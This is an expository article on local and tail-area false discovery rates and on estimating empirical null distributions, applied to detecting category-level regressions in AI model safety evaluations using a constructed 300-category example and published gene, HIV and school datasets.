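To find the probability that a category is null given its z-score, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability p0 by the density of that z-score among null categories, then divides by its density among all categories:

fdr(z) = Pr(null | z) = p0·f0(z) / f(z)

This is the local false discovery rate, and 1 − fdr(z) is the probability of a real effect.

Counting gives the same ratio. In the prostate cancer data, Efron found 17 genes with z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where the model predicted 2.68 null genes. Dividing 2.68 by 17 gives an fdr of about 0.16, so roughly one in six of those genes is probably null.

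The count doesn't involve f1, so a developer doesn't have to guess how large real regressions tend to be. The denominator comes directly from the data. The value of p0 matters little when it is close to 1, and setting it to exactly 1 gives an upper bound on the fdr. The largest errors can therefore come from a wrong f0.

Efron assumes that p0 is at least 0.90, because large-scale testing is usually meant to find a short list of cases worth studying. This assumption is plausible for a minor model update but less so for a model trained from scratch, which could easily differ from its predecessor in more than a tenth of categories.

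### A constructed example with 300 categories

This example uses invented numbers, so we know which categories are null. Each model answers 400 prompts per category once, and its unsafe rate is near 5%. The unpaired standard error of the difference in rates is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 1.54 percentage points. Of the 300 categories, 282 are null, so the null proportion p0 is 0.94. Their z-scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1.5. The z-scores of the 18 non-null categories come from a normal distribution with mean 5 and the same standard deviation.

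In terms of rates, a null mean of 0.4 is a rise of 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.6 points, in every category. A judge that dislikes the new model's style could produce such a rise. The null standard deviation of 1.5 implies an excess spread τ of 1.54 × √(1.5² − 1), or about 1.7 points. In the non-null categories the average rise is 7.7 points. (The example keeps s at 1.54 throughout for simplicity. In practice s grows with the unsafe rate, and a z-score of 5 would require a rise of nearly 11 points.)

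Take a category with a z-score of 3, a rise of 4.6 points. The null density there is 0.0592 and the non-null density is 0.1093, so

f(3) = 0.94 × 0.0592 + 0.06 × 0.1093 = 0.0622

and the fdr is 0.89. An analyst who used the theoretical null would put its density at 3, which is 0.0044, into the numerator and get an fdr of 0.07. That analyst would be 93% sure of a real regression in a category that is 89% likely to be null.

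| z-score | fdr, theoretical null | fdr, true null | Expected categories at or above z | Expected null categories among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 57.9 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 28.1 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.52 | 15.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.12 | 9.3 | 0.3 |

A real dataset of similar size shows nearly as large a reversal. Efron's *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* analyses 444 z-scores from a study of 1,391 HIV patients. Each z-score tested whether one of six drugs caused mutations at one of 74 sites on the virus's genome. The centre of the histogram had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20, much closer to the theoretical null than in the constructed example. Switching from the theoretical to the empirical null still raised the estimated fdr at z = −3 from 0.097 to 0.612 and reduced the number of cases with an fdr below 0.10 from 53 to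 35.

### P-values and the other categories

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the category is null, whereas the fdr is the probability that the category is null given the result. The two can differ greatly even when the null distribution is correct. In the constructed example, a z-score of 3 has a two-sided p-value of 0.083 under the true null but an fdr of 0.89. Scores of 3 are uncommon among null categories, but the fdr is high because 282 categories are null and only 18 are not.

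Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, point out that calculating the probability of the null from a z-score of 3 also requires the prior probability of the null and the distribution of z-scores when the null is false. With a single test, the analyst has to supply both from judgement. With hundreds of similar tests, the analyst can estimate much of this information from the data, which is why statisticians call the approach empirical Bayes.

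A category's fdr therefore depends on the results in other categories. A textbook chapter, *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, raises this as an objection to false discovery rates generally, since it may not make sense for one gene's significance to depend on all the others. In the constructed example, a z-score of 5 has an fdr of 0.12. If only 3 of the 300 categories were non-null instead of 18, the same z-score would have an fdr of 0.47. The category's own evidence is the same, but real changes are rarer, so a false alarm is more likely. This dependence is reasonable if the categories are comparable, but misleading if someone has padded the evaluation with hundreds of categories that could never have changed.

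Another objection is that a category either changed or it didn't, so it has no probability of being null. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by redefining the fdr without a prior. They treat the true status of every hypothesis as fixed and define the fdr at z as the expected share of nulls among all the test statistics near z. The fdr is then the probability that a case picked only for its score is null. It is also calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the cases with an fdr of 0.25 are null.

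One of their examples has 1,147 species of gut bacteria whose abundances depend on one another in complicated ways, so modelling each species as an independent draw from a prior would be hard to defend. The same is true of safety categories such as phishing, fraud and identity theft, which overlap in subject and often in wording. The frequentist definition of the fdr does not require such a model, although strong dependence still makes the fdr harder to estimate.

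### The tail-area rate and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with all the categories beyond a threshold rather than those near one z-score. The corresponding probability is the tail-area false discovery rate, written Fdr with a capital F:

Fdr(z) = Pr(null | z-score of z or more) = p0·(1 − F0(z)) / (1 − F(z))

F0(z) is the probability that a null category scores below z, and F(z) is the same probability across all categories. In the constructed example, 11.7 of the 28.1 categories at or above 3 are null, so Fdr(3) is 0.42.

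Benjamini and Hochberg presented their rule without any Bayesian reasoning, but it amounts to estimating this quantity. Set p0 to 1 and replace 1 − F(z) with the observed share of categories at or above z. If the category of rank i has a one-sided p-value p_(i), there are i categories at or above its z-score, where chance alone would put N × p_(i). The estimated Fdr is therefore

N × p_(i) / i

Requiring this estimate to be at most q is the same as requiring p_(i) to be at most i × q/N, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) gives the calculation for the prostate data, this time with p0 estimated at 0.932. In those data, 28 genes had z-scores of 3.3 or more, compared with 2.71 expected null genes, so the estimated Fdr is 0.097.

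Fdr(z) is the average fdr over everything in the tail, and individual values can differ widely from it. On the negative side of the prostate data, 25 genes had z-scores of −3.39 or below, with an average fdr of about 0.105. Their individual values ranged from 0.20 at the boundary down to 0.01 at −4.4. The difference between the average and the fdr at the boundary can be larger. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper with the false discovery rate controlled at 5%, and in some settings the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time.

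In the constructed example, an analyst who knows the true null and sets q to 0.10 will flag about 14 categories, those with z-scores of about 4.3 or higher. Only one or two of them will be null, consistent with q, but a category at the edge of the list has an fdr of 0.37. Someone who plans to retrain the model to fix that category needs to know its fdr.

Software often reports a q-value, or adjusted p-value, for each test, which is the smallest q at which Benjamini–Hochberg would flag that test. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, runs many tests per model and counts those with adjusted p-values below 0.05 as positive. This cutoff is sound for the list of positives as a whole, but a q-value is not the chance that a particular result is false. Xiang and colleagues simulated 3,000 z-scores, 150 of them non-null with a mean of 2, and found that a result with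 a q-value of 0.25 could have about a 50% chance of being null.

Soloff and colleagues also designed a procedure that limits the error at the edge of the list. Their support line procedure flags the k smallest p-values, choosing k to maximise

ℓ × k/N − p_(k)

where ℓ is a level set in advance. If the p-values are independent and the null is correct, the probability that the last flagged result is false is p0 × ℓ. Mostow and Xiang (2026), in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, gain power by first estimating how many hypotheses are null, although in their simulations only some versions kept the error under control when the p-values were positively dependent.

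All these rules depend on the null. In the constructed example, Benjamini–Hochberg with the theoretical null and q = 0.10 would flag about 54 regressions, of which about 36 would be null. That is two thirds of the list instead of the intended tenth.

### Estimating the mixture density

To compute an fdr for each category, the analyst needs a value for f at every observed z-score. Raw counts are too erratic to provide these values. In the constructed example, with bins half a unit wide, the bin centred on 3 contains about nine categories on average and the bin centred on 5 contains fewer than three, so one extra category in the latter would noticeably change the estimate.

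The usual solution is Lindsey's method, which Xiang and colleagues trace to a 1974 paper. It fits a smooth curve to the histogram:

1. Divide the z-axis into K bins of equal width Δ. Let x_k be the midpoint of bin k and y_k the number of z-scores in it.
2. Treat each y_k as a Poisson count, the standard model for the number of events in an interval, with expected value ν_k. This expected value is approximately N × Δ × f(x_k).
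3. Model the logarithm of ν_k as a polynomial in x_k and estimate its coefficients by Poisson regression, which most statistical software includes:

log ν_k = β0 + β1·x_k + β2·x_k² + … + β7·x_k⁷

4. Divide the fitted ν_k by N × Δ to get the estimate of f(x_k).

Working with the logarithm keeps the estimated density positive. A polynomial of degree two would make f a normal curve, because the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola. The higher powers let the tails take other shapes, such as a bulge of real regressions on the right. Smoothing is reasonable because every z-score contains sampling error, which blurs any sharp features in the distribution of true changes. It also raised the estimated fdr for the prostate bin with 17 genes from 0.16 to 0.24.

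The standard implementation is locfdr, a package for the statistical language R. According to *locfdr Vignette* (Efron, Turnbull and Narasimhan, 2015), the package by default uses a natural spline, a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces, with seven degrees of freedom. It assumes more than about 200 cases, so an evaluation with 300 categories is large enough, but one with the 16 policy areas of an Anthropic system card is not. The vignette recommends using fewer bins than the default when there are fewer than about 1,000 cases, and plotting the fitted curve over the histogram.

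The fitted density can be quite accurate at this size. In a simulation with 1,500 cases and a known null, Efron found that estimates of an fdr of 0.12 had a standard error of about 0.01. With 250 cases, the standard error would be about 0.025. Correlation between cases increases these errors, as does estimating δ0, σ0 and p0 from the centre of the histogram.

*Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (Soloff and Weinstein, 2026) assumes only that the null is symmetric about zero and that real effects are mostly positive. The frequency of scores near −w then estimates how often chance alone produces scores near +w, and the ratio f(−w)/f(w) approximates the fdr. In safety testing, apparent improvements serve as a control group for apparent regressions. The method works for a null of any width, but it can be wrong if the null is not centred on zero. In the constructed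 example, the null is centred on 0.4, so the ratio at z = 3 is 0.31, far below the true fdr of 0.89. Subtracting 0.4 from every z-score would bring the ratio to 0.89. Real improvements would also raise the ratio and hide some regressions.

### The 0.2 cutoff

Efron reports cases with an fdr of 0.2 or less. He calls this cutoff subjective and defends it because a much higher one would waste investigators' time on false leads. Xiang and colleagues note that it is also the best cutoff for someone who considers a false flag four times as bad as a missed change.

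An fdr cutoff of 0.2 requires stronger evidence than the usual threshold for a single test. At an fdr of 0.2, the odds in favour of a real effect are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If p0 is at least 0.9, the odds before seeing the z-score were at most 1 to 9, so the data must multiply the odds by at least 36. This multiplier is the Bayes factor, f1(z)/f0(z), which measures how much more probable the z-score is in a non-null category than in a null one. Efron puts the usual threshold for a single test at a Bayes factor of about 3.

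In the constructed example, p0 is 0.94 and the required Bayes factor is about 63. A z-score of 3 gives a Bayes factor of only 1.8, which is very weak evidence, although the same z-score would look decisive in a single test. The fdr falls to 0.2 at a z-score of about 4.7, which corresponds to a rise of 7.3 points. On average, 11 categories pass this threshold, of which 10 are real regressions and fewer than one is null. The other 8 real regressions do not pass, so a high fdr is not good evidence that a category is unchanged.

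With the theoretical null, the same cutoff would flag about 43 regressions, 26 of them false. It would also flag about three improvements, although the example contains no real improvements.

### Categories with their own prior

So far, every category with the same z-score has received the same fdr. But a developer often knows more about a category than its z-score. For example, if engineers have just rewritten the new model's training data on medical advice, the medical categories are more likely to have changed than the rest.

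Efron's adjustment replaces the overall p0 with a separate null probability p0(i) for category i. It first compares the two sets of prior odds:

r_i = [p0(i) / (1 − p0(i))] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

and then corrects the fdr:

fdr_i(z) = fdr(z) × r_i / (1 − (1 − r_i) × fdr(z))

This is the same as multiplying the odds that the category is null by r_i. Suppose the overall p0 is 0.9, and a category has an fdr of 0.40 and its own null probability of 0.5. Then r_i is 1/9. The odds of null fall from 0.40/0.60, or 0.667, to 0.074, and the fdr falls to 0.069, which moves the category from outside the cutoff to well inside it.

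This adjustment can change a category's fdr enough that developers could abuse it. In the constructed example, a category with a z-score of 4 has an fdr of 0.52. Setting that category's own null probability to 0.5 lowers the fdr to 0.07, while setting it to 0.8 lowers the fdr only to 0.22, which just misses the cutoff. Developers should therefore record these probabilities before they see the scores. If they choose them afterwards, they are likely to count the same evidence twice or to excuse an unwelcome result.

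Xiang and colleagues instead suggest calculating the fdr within a smaller group of similar hypotheses. This avoids choosing a number by hand, but 20 medical categories are too few to estimate a density. Efron also recommends giving investigators the full list of fdr values, including those above the cutoff, so that they can apply their own priors. A system card would need one extra column to report these values.

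### What counts as a real effect

A low fdr means that a category's difference is larger than the null distribution would readily explain. It does not measure whether the change is harmful. The extra unsafe responses may be trivial breaches of a strict rubric, or harmless answers that the judge mislabels in that one category. A real effect may also come from something other than training, since a revised system prompt, a broken translation or a limit on response length can change the unsafe rate in a few categories.

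Conversely, some null categories may really have changed. If the excess spread of 1.7 points in the constructed example comes from many small changes in the model's behaviour rather than from the judge, the null contains real regressions of two or three points.

Efron faced this ambiguity with the HIV drug data. The best-fitting model put 61% of the true effects at exactly zero, 29% at small non-zero values and 11% far from zero. If the small effects count as findings, p0 is 0.61, the theoretical null is appropriate, and about 174 of the 444 cases belong on the list. If they don't, p0 rises to 0.89 and the null becomes almost identical to the empirical one. Efron prefers the word "interesting" to "significant" because, with enough patients, every small effect would become statistically significant, even those not worth pursuing.

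The method can work well even when the boundary is not sharp. In another of Efron's examples, 90% of the true effects were scattered closely around zero and 10% around 2.5, in units of the standard error. The fdr from an empirical null closely matched the exact probability that a case's true effect was below 1.5, while the fdr from the theoretical null matched it poorly.

Efron also suggests treating an effect as signal if it would return at the same size in a repeat of the study, and as noise if it would change at random. For safety evaluations, the classification depends on what changes in the repeat. A judge's bias, for example, persists in a rerun with the same judge but may not with a different one. Before choosing a null, the developer therefore has to decide under which conditions a finding should hold.

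A more direct approach is to state the smallest change that matters. *Multiple Testing Of Composite Null Hypotheses With High Dimensional Count Data* (2026) develops local false discovery rates for the null hypothesis that the true effect lies between −ε and +ε, where the analyst chooses ε. A developer could set ε to two percentage points and estimate the probability that a category's true change is larger. This makes the definition of "real" explicit, and the tolerance doesn't widen because many categories changed a little. But the developer still needs an accurate model of the measurement error. A judge bias of four points would count as a real change here too, unless the developer could measure the bias separately.

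## Estimating the null from the central z-scores

The constructed example used the true null, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1.5. A real developer doesn't know these numbers and has to estimate them, along with p0, from the same 300 z-scores that contain the real changes. Efron estimates them from the middle of the histogram. Real changes mostly produce z-scores far from zero, so the central peak should reflect how unchanged categories vary. The analyst fits a normal curve to the peak and extends it into the tails to estimate how many null categories should fall there.

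Estimating the null from the central z-scores works only if most of the z-scores near the centre of the histogram come from null categories. Efron calls this the zero assumption.

### Why the histogram needs an assumption

The data reveal the mixture density f but not how it divides into null and non-null parts. For any amount c between 0 and p1,

p0·f0 + p1·f1 = (p0·f0 + c·f1) + (p1 − c)·f1

The right-hand side moves part of the non-null density into the null without changing f, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. In the constructed example, moving half of the non-null density would raise the null share from 0.94 to 0.97 and the fdr at z = 5 from 0.12 to 0.56.

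Requiring the null to be normal rules out that move, because a normal curve plus part of a bump at 5 is not normal, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose the histogram is exactly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. One explanation is that no category has changed and the standard errors are a third too small. Another is that the standard errors are correct, two thirds of the categories are unchanged, and the other 100 have changed, about half for better and half for worse. A standard normal curve with weight 2/3 fits entirely under the wider one and touches it at zero, so the remainder is a valid density for the changed categories.

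An analyst who uses the theoretical null accepts the second explanation, while one who uses the empirical null accepts the first. The choice depends on knowledge from outside the histogram, such as whether 100 real changes would be surprising for this release.

### Central matching

Efron gives two algorithms for estimating the null. Central matching relies on the fact that the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola. If nearly all of f near its peak comes from p0·f0, then log f is approximately

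log p0 − ½[δ0²/σ0² + log(2πσ0²)] + (δ0/σ0²)·z − z²/(2σ0²)

The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate f by Lindsey's method.
2. Fit the curve β0 + β1z + β2z² by least squares to the logarithm of the estimate, using only bins near the peak.
3. Match the coefficients to the formula above:

σ0 = (−2β2)^(−1/2)

δ0 = β1σ0²

log p0 = β0 + ½[δ0²/σ0² + log(2πσ0²)]

The formula for σ0 needs the minus sign because β2 is negative at a peak. Efron's 2004 paper includes it, but the 2007 and 2008 papers leave it out.

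In the constructed example, fitting the exact mixture density within 1.5 units of the null mean gives β0 = −1.422, β1 = 0.179 and β2 = −0.220. These coefficients give σ0 = 1.51, δ0 = 0.41 and p0 = 0.945, close to the true values of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.94. The 18 changed categories barely affect the fit because few of their z-scores fall near the peak.

Non-null cases could affect the estimates more if their true effects were closer to zero. Efron worked out the worst case, assuming that the theoretical null is correct for the null cases. If 10% of cases are non-null, no arrangement of their true effects can move the centre of the peak by more than 0.07 or raise σ0 above 1.04. σ0 rises most when these effects are all about 1.5 standard errors from zero. If 30% of cases are non-null, the limits are 0.27 and 1.22.

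These limits help to interpret a wide peak. If an evaluation of 300 categories has a σ0 of 1.4 that is not due to chance, either the standard errors are too small or more than 90 categories have changed.

The estimate of p0 is less reliable because any non-null z-scores near zero count as null. In simulations with a true p0 of 0.90, Efron's estimates averaged 0.92 to 0.93. This error has little effect on the fdr when p0 is close to 1.

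### Truncated maximum likelihood

Truncated maximum likelihood skips the curve fitting and works directly with the z-scores in a central interval from a to b. It makes a strict version of the zero assumption, that non-null categories never fall inside the interval. Let N0 be the number of z-scores in the interval and H the probability that a null z-score falls there:

H = Φ((b − δ0)/σ0) − Φ((a − δ0)/σ0)

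where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A randomly chosen category then falls in the interval with probability θ = p0·H, and the likelihood is

L = θ^N0 · (1 − θ)^(N − N0) × Π φ(z_i; δ0, σ0)/H

The product runs over the z-scores in the interval, and φ(z; δ0, σ0) is the normal density with mean δ0 and standard deviation σ0. The terms in θ depend only on how many z-scores fall inside the interval, so the best estimate of θ is N0/N. The product depends on how those z-scores are spread within the interval, and maximising it numerically gives the estimates of δ0 and σ0. Dividing the estimate of θ by H then gives the estimate of p0.

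In simulations, Efron estimated the null from z-scores between −2 and 2. He called this interval arbitrary and warned that the method depends strongly on it. Cai made the same criticism in *Comment* (2008), a published response to Efron, and noted that the effect on the final list of findings was unknown.

This table shows the trade-off in the constructed example. The middle columns give the values the method would converge to with unlimited categories from the same mixture. The last column gives the approximate standard deviation of the σ0 estimate with 300 categories.

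| Interval | δ0 | σ0 | p0 | fdr at z = 5 | Chance error in σ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.12 | |
| −1.6 to 2.4 | 0.41 | 1.51 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| −2.6 to 3.4 | 0.43 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| −3.6 to 4.4 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

A wide interval includes real regressions, which make the estimated null too wide. Here the widest interval pushes a category with a z-score of 5 past the 0.2 cutoff. A narrow interval avoids this bias but covers too little of the curve to estimate its width well. An interval of −2 to 2 contains 95% of standard normal z-scores but only about 80% of those from this null, so a fixed interval performs worst when the null is wide. Central matching adapts better, according to Efron, but its estimates, especially of δ0, can vary a great deal.

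The locfdr package uses maximum likelihood by default and also reports the central matching estimates. It makes sense to compare the two and to try several intervals. If a category's fdr crosses the cutoff when the interval changes slightly, the data aren't enough to tell whether that category changed.

### Four data sets

Efron's examples show how much the empirical null can change the findings. The gene counts below come from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 0.10 level, and the protein peak and school counts are cases with an fdr below 0.2.

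| Data | N | δ0 | σ0 | Findings, theoretical null | Findings, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer genes (BRCA) | 3,226 | −0.02 | 1.58 | 107 | 0 |
| HIV genes | 7,680 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 22 | 180 |
| Protein peaks in heart patients | 230 | −0.02 | 1.29 | 6 | 1 |
| California high schools | 3,748 | −0.35 | 1.52 | about 8 times as many | 75 |

(The introduction to Efron's 2007 paper gives the HIV mean as −0.011. This is a misprint, since the rest of the paper has −0.11 or −0.107.)

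In the breast cancer data, the central peak seems to account for the whole histogram. Efron found 35 genes with an fdr below 0.1 under the theoretical null, but none with an fdr below 0.9 under the empirical null. The tails were slightly shorter than those of the fitted normal curve, so no genes stood out as outliers. The two groups of patients may still differ in gene activity, but any differences were no larger than the general spread of the z-scores, which correlated measurements had inflated.

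The HIV gene data come from a different study than the drug-mutation data discussed earlier. That study compared four infected men with four uninfected ones, and its histogram of z-scores was too narrow. Fitting the theoretical null to the central peak gave an estimated p0 of about 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. An estimate above 1 is a sign that the z-scores are less spread out than the theory predicts. The likely cause here was correlation across both groups, which made the measurements within each group look noisy but mostly cancelled in the difference between groups. Unpaired standard errors narrow the z-scores in much the same way when two models answer the same prompts.

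The protein and school data are closer to a safety evaluation. The protein study has about as many cases as a large evaluation has categories. Each z-score measures how strongly one peak in a blood-protein spectrum predicts survival among 551 heart disease patients. Like a category's z-score, it is computed with a standard formula, and its null distribution should be standard normal in large samples. The central spread was still 29% wider than that of a standard normal, and correcting for this removed five of the six findings.

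The schools resemble categories because each school has its own students, just as each category has its own prompts, whereas a gene study measures every gene in the same few patients. The schools' z-scores also use the unpaired standard error. Like categories, schools differ in many ways that the formula ignores, and students in one school may have correlated results, as reworded versions of one prompt may. Of the 75 schools that the empirical null flagged, 30 had unusually small gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged students and 45 had unusually large ones.

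Efron questions whether the two-groups model suits the schools. Most genes probably have nothing to do with a given disease, but there is no obvious reason why most schools should have the same gap. If the true gaps vary continuously, estimating each one is more natural than asking which are null. The usual approach is shrinkage, which pulls each noisy estimate towards the average. If all the excess spread in the school data were real, the best estimate for each school would lie about 57% as far from the average as its observed gap.

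The same doubt applies to a new model that differs a little from its predecessor in every category. In that case, the developer could report shrunken estimates of each change, with their uncertainty. But shrinkage doesn't avoid the measurement problem, because the 57% figure is correct only if the standard errors are right. If a biased judge caused the excess spread, the estimates should shrink much further.

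### Precision with 300 categories

Estimating the null adds error. Efron measured this error by repeatedly simulating 1,500 independent z-scores, 90% of them from a standard normal null and the rest with true effects averaging 3. The central matching estimates of δ0 and σ0 had standard deviations of 0.056 and 0.029, respectively. With maximum likelihood, both standard deviations were 0.031.

These errors are roughly proportional to 1/√N, so they are √5 ≈ 2.24 times as large for 300 categories. The standard deviations would then be about 0.13 for δ0 and 0.065 for σ0 with central matching, and about 0.07 for both with maximum likelihood. An estimated σ0 between about 0.86 and 1.14 is therefore compatible with the theoretical null. By the same scaling, the protein study's σ0 of 1.29 has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so its excess over 1 is unlikely to be due to chance if the peaks are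 independent.

A small error in σ0 has a large effect in the tails. The next table scales Efron's results for log fdr to 300 categories. The last column shows the range within one standard deviation of the true value.

| z | True fdr | SD of log fdr, theoretical null | SD of log fdr, empirical null | Typical range, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
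| 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| 4.0 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.002 to 0.015 |

The relative error grows with z, but it matters most near the 0.2 cutoff. A category at z = 3.5 stays well below the cutoff even if its estimate is more than double the true value, but at z = 3, ordinary sampling error in estimating the null can remove a real regression from the list.

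Nearly all of the extra error comes from estimating δ0 and σ0. Efron calculated that knowing p0 and f exactly would reduce it by less than 1%. Using tail areas instead of densities doesn't help, since the tail-area rate varied even more than the fdr. A less flexible curve for f is an easy improvement. Reducing its degrees of freedom from seven to five cut the standard errors by about a third, which may be worthwhile with only 300 categories.

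All these figures assume independent z-scores. In the drug-mutation study, the 444 z-scores came from the same patients, so Efron recomputed everything on random resamples of the patients. This gave standard errors of 0.09 for δ0 and 0.08 for σ0. The estimates, δ0 = −0.35 and σ0 = 1.20, were therefore very unlikely under a standard normal null, even allowing for the correlations.

Efron calls the empirical null "an expensive luxury" in terms of efficiency. Whether to use it depends on how wrong the theoretical null is. In the constructed example, the theoretical null gives an fdr of 0.07 at z = 3 when the true value is 0.89, an error far larger than any in the table. But if the true σ0 were 1.05, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.07 could easily be further from the truth than the theoretical value of 1. A developer with 300 categories has a strong case for the empirical null when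 the estimated σ0 is 1.3 or more, and a weak one when it is 1.1.

### Medians, frequencies and single-peaked effects

The simplest alternative is to take the median of the z-scores as δ0 and a rescaled median distance from it as σ0:

σ0 = median of |z_i − δ0| / 0.674

The divisor makes the estimate correct for a normal distribution. The method needs no bins, fitted curves or choice of interval, but it treats the whole histogram as null, so real regressions pull the median to the right and widen the spread. In the constructed example it would give δ0 = 0.52 and σ0 = 1.62. Even with the correct p0, the fdr at z = 5 would then be 0.27 instead of 0.12, and the category would miss the cutoff.

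Quantiles further from the centre give worse estimates of σ0. In the drug-mutation data, Efron tried estimating σ0 as half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which gave 1.47, compared with 1.20 from the curvature of the peak.

If real changes go in only one direction, the analyst can avoid this bias by fitting the null to quantiles on the unaffected side. A developer who is confident that the new model has few real improvements could estimate the null from the left half of the histogram. That confidence has to rest on evidence other than these z-scores, because real improvements would widen the left half just as real regressions widen the right.

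A more elaborate method comes from Jin and Cai (2007), in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*. It uses Fourier analysis, which describes the histogram as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For each frequency t, the analyst computes

C(t) = average of exp(√−1 · t · z) over all categories

The null contributes a term of size p0·exp(−σ0²t²/2). As t rises, wide distributions fade from C(t) faster than narrow ones. If the non-null z-scores are more spread out than the null ones, then at a high enough frequency nearly all of C(t) comes from the null. The analyst can then read σ0 from how fast the size of C(t) falls and δ0 from how fast its phase turns:

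σ0² = −(d|C(t)|/dt) / (t·|C(t)|)

If t is too high, chance error is much larger than the remaining signal. Jin and Cai recommend the value of t at which |C(t)| falls to N^(−0.1), which is 0.57 for 300 categories.

This method relaxes the zero assumption, since non-null z-scores may lie near the centre as long as they are spread out. It still requires that the null is normal, that more than half of the cases are null, and that no non-null case has a smaller variance than the null. In simulations with 10% non-null cases, the typical error of Jin and Cai's estimator of σ0 fell from 0.009 with 10,000 cases to 0.002 with 640,000. The error of Efron's 2004 estimator stayed at about 0.03 because it came from bias that more data cannot remove.

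The constructed example violates the requirement for spread. Its 18 regressions form one cluster exactly as wide as the null, so their contribution to C(t) fades no faster than the null's. At the recommended frequency, the method would give a reasonable σ0 of 1.54 but a δ0 of 0.10 instead of 0.4. A release that worsens results in a few related categories by similar amounts could produce such a cluster.

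On the breast cancer data, Jin and Cai estimated σ0 at 1.53, compared with 1.62 from Efron's method. With the narrower null, some genes passed, but only at false discovery rates above 0.9. At a rate of 0.94, for example, 496 genes passed, of which about 30 would be real. As in Efron's analysis, the data could not identify particular genes with any confidence.

Later theoretical work has also favoured Fourier methods. Cai and Jin (2010), in *Optimal rates of convergence for estimating the null density*, used them to build estimators whose errors shrink as fast as any method's can. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) calls them "arguably the most successful" estimators, and argues that theory should cover cases where nearly half of the effects are non-null. These results are for very large N, so we can infer little from them about performance with 300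 categories.

The statistician Matthew Stephens proposed a different assumption in 2016. *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption* (Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh, 2024) describes him as modelling the non-null effects as a mixture of normal distributions with a single peak. If that peak is at zero, small real changes are more common than large ones, which is plausible for many model updates. A peak at zero also contradicts the zero assumption, because it puts many non-null z-scores near the centre.

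The two assumptions can give very different values of p0. In one of Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh's examples, 60% of the true effects are exactly zero and the rest follow a single-peaked distribution centred on zero. Under the zero assumption, the estimate of p0 would be about 88%. The single-peak assumption can give a more accurate estimate, but only if the standard errors are correct, because the model in this example takes the noise to be standard normal. If a judge's bias had widened the histogram, the model would count the extra spread as real change.

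### When an unknown null can be learned

There is a limit to how well any method can estimate an unknown null. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, derived this limit by comparing real procedures with an oracle, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses the true δ0 and σ0. They assumed independent test statistics and a normal null that covers more than half of the cases, but allowed the non-null cases to follow any distributions.

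Suppose k of n tests are non-null. If k is much smaller than n/log n, Benjamini–Hochberg with a null estimated from the median and the rescaled median distance from it does essentially as well as the oracle, which knows the true null. If k is much larger than n/log n, no procedure can match the oracle in every case. Any procedure that controls false discoveries will, for some arrangements of the non-null cases, have a substantial chance of finding none of them, while the oracle finds many.

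The reason is the same ambiguity as in the histogram with standard deviation 1.5. With enough non-null cases, an adversary can arrange them so that two quite different nulls produce indistinguishable data. A procedure that avoids false findings under the wider null must then miss real findings when the narrower null is correct.

For 300 categories, n/log n is about 53. This threshold is rough because the theorem describes behavior as n grows and doesn't fix the constants. But Roquain and Verzelen call the routine use of empirical nulls questionable once non-null cases reach around 10%, which would be 30 categories. Knowing σ0 in advance relaxes the limit to n/√(log n), or about 126 categories. Measuring the spread independently is therefore valuable even if the mean remains unknown.

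The impossibility result concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier on real data. Roquain and Verzelen therefore provide a way to check a particular data set. The analyst chooses an upper bound on the number of non-null cases, and the method returns a confidence region, a set of null distributions compatible with the data. The analyst then runs Benjamini–Hochberg with each null in the region. If the list of findings hardly changes, it is reliable. If some of these nulls produce no findings, the analyst should probably report none. On several of the gene data sets, this check rejected the standard normal null but accepted a normal null with a different mean and spread, which supports Efron's choice of a normal curve.

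A developer could use the same check before a release. Assuming at most 30 categories changed, for example, the check would show which regressions remain flagged under every plausible null. Categories with small or zero counts need a different null, and a release that changes most categories violates the assumption that most categories follow the null.

### What an fdr means under the zero assumption

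The zero assumption also affects the meaning of the fdr. The strict form of the assumption is that non-null categories have zero density at z = 0. This cannot be true if z-scores contain normal noise, because a category with a real change of one standard error will often get a z-score near zero. Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh therefore asked what the standard software estimates. Their answer applies when the null is standard normal and the distribution of true effects is symmetric.

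They found that the software estimates the probability that an effect is inactive, rather than the probability that it is exactly zero. An effect of x standard errors counts as active with probability

1 − exp(−x²/2)

An effect of zero never counts as active. The probability of counting as active is 0.39 for an effect of one standard error, 0.86 for two and 0.99 for three. So if a category's standard error is two percentage points, a real rise of two points is more likely to count as inactive than active.

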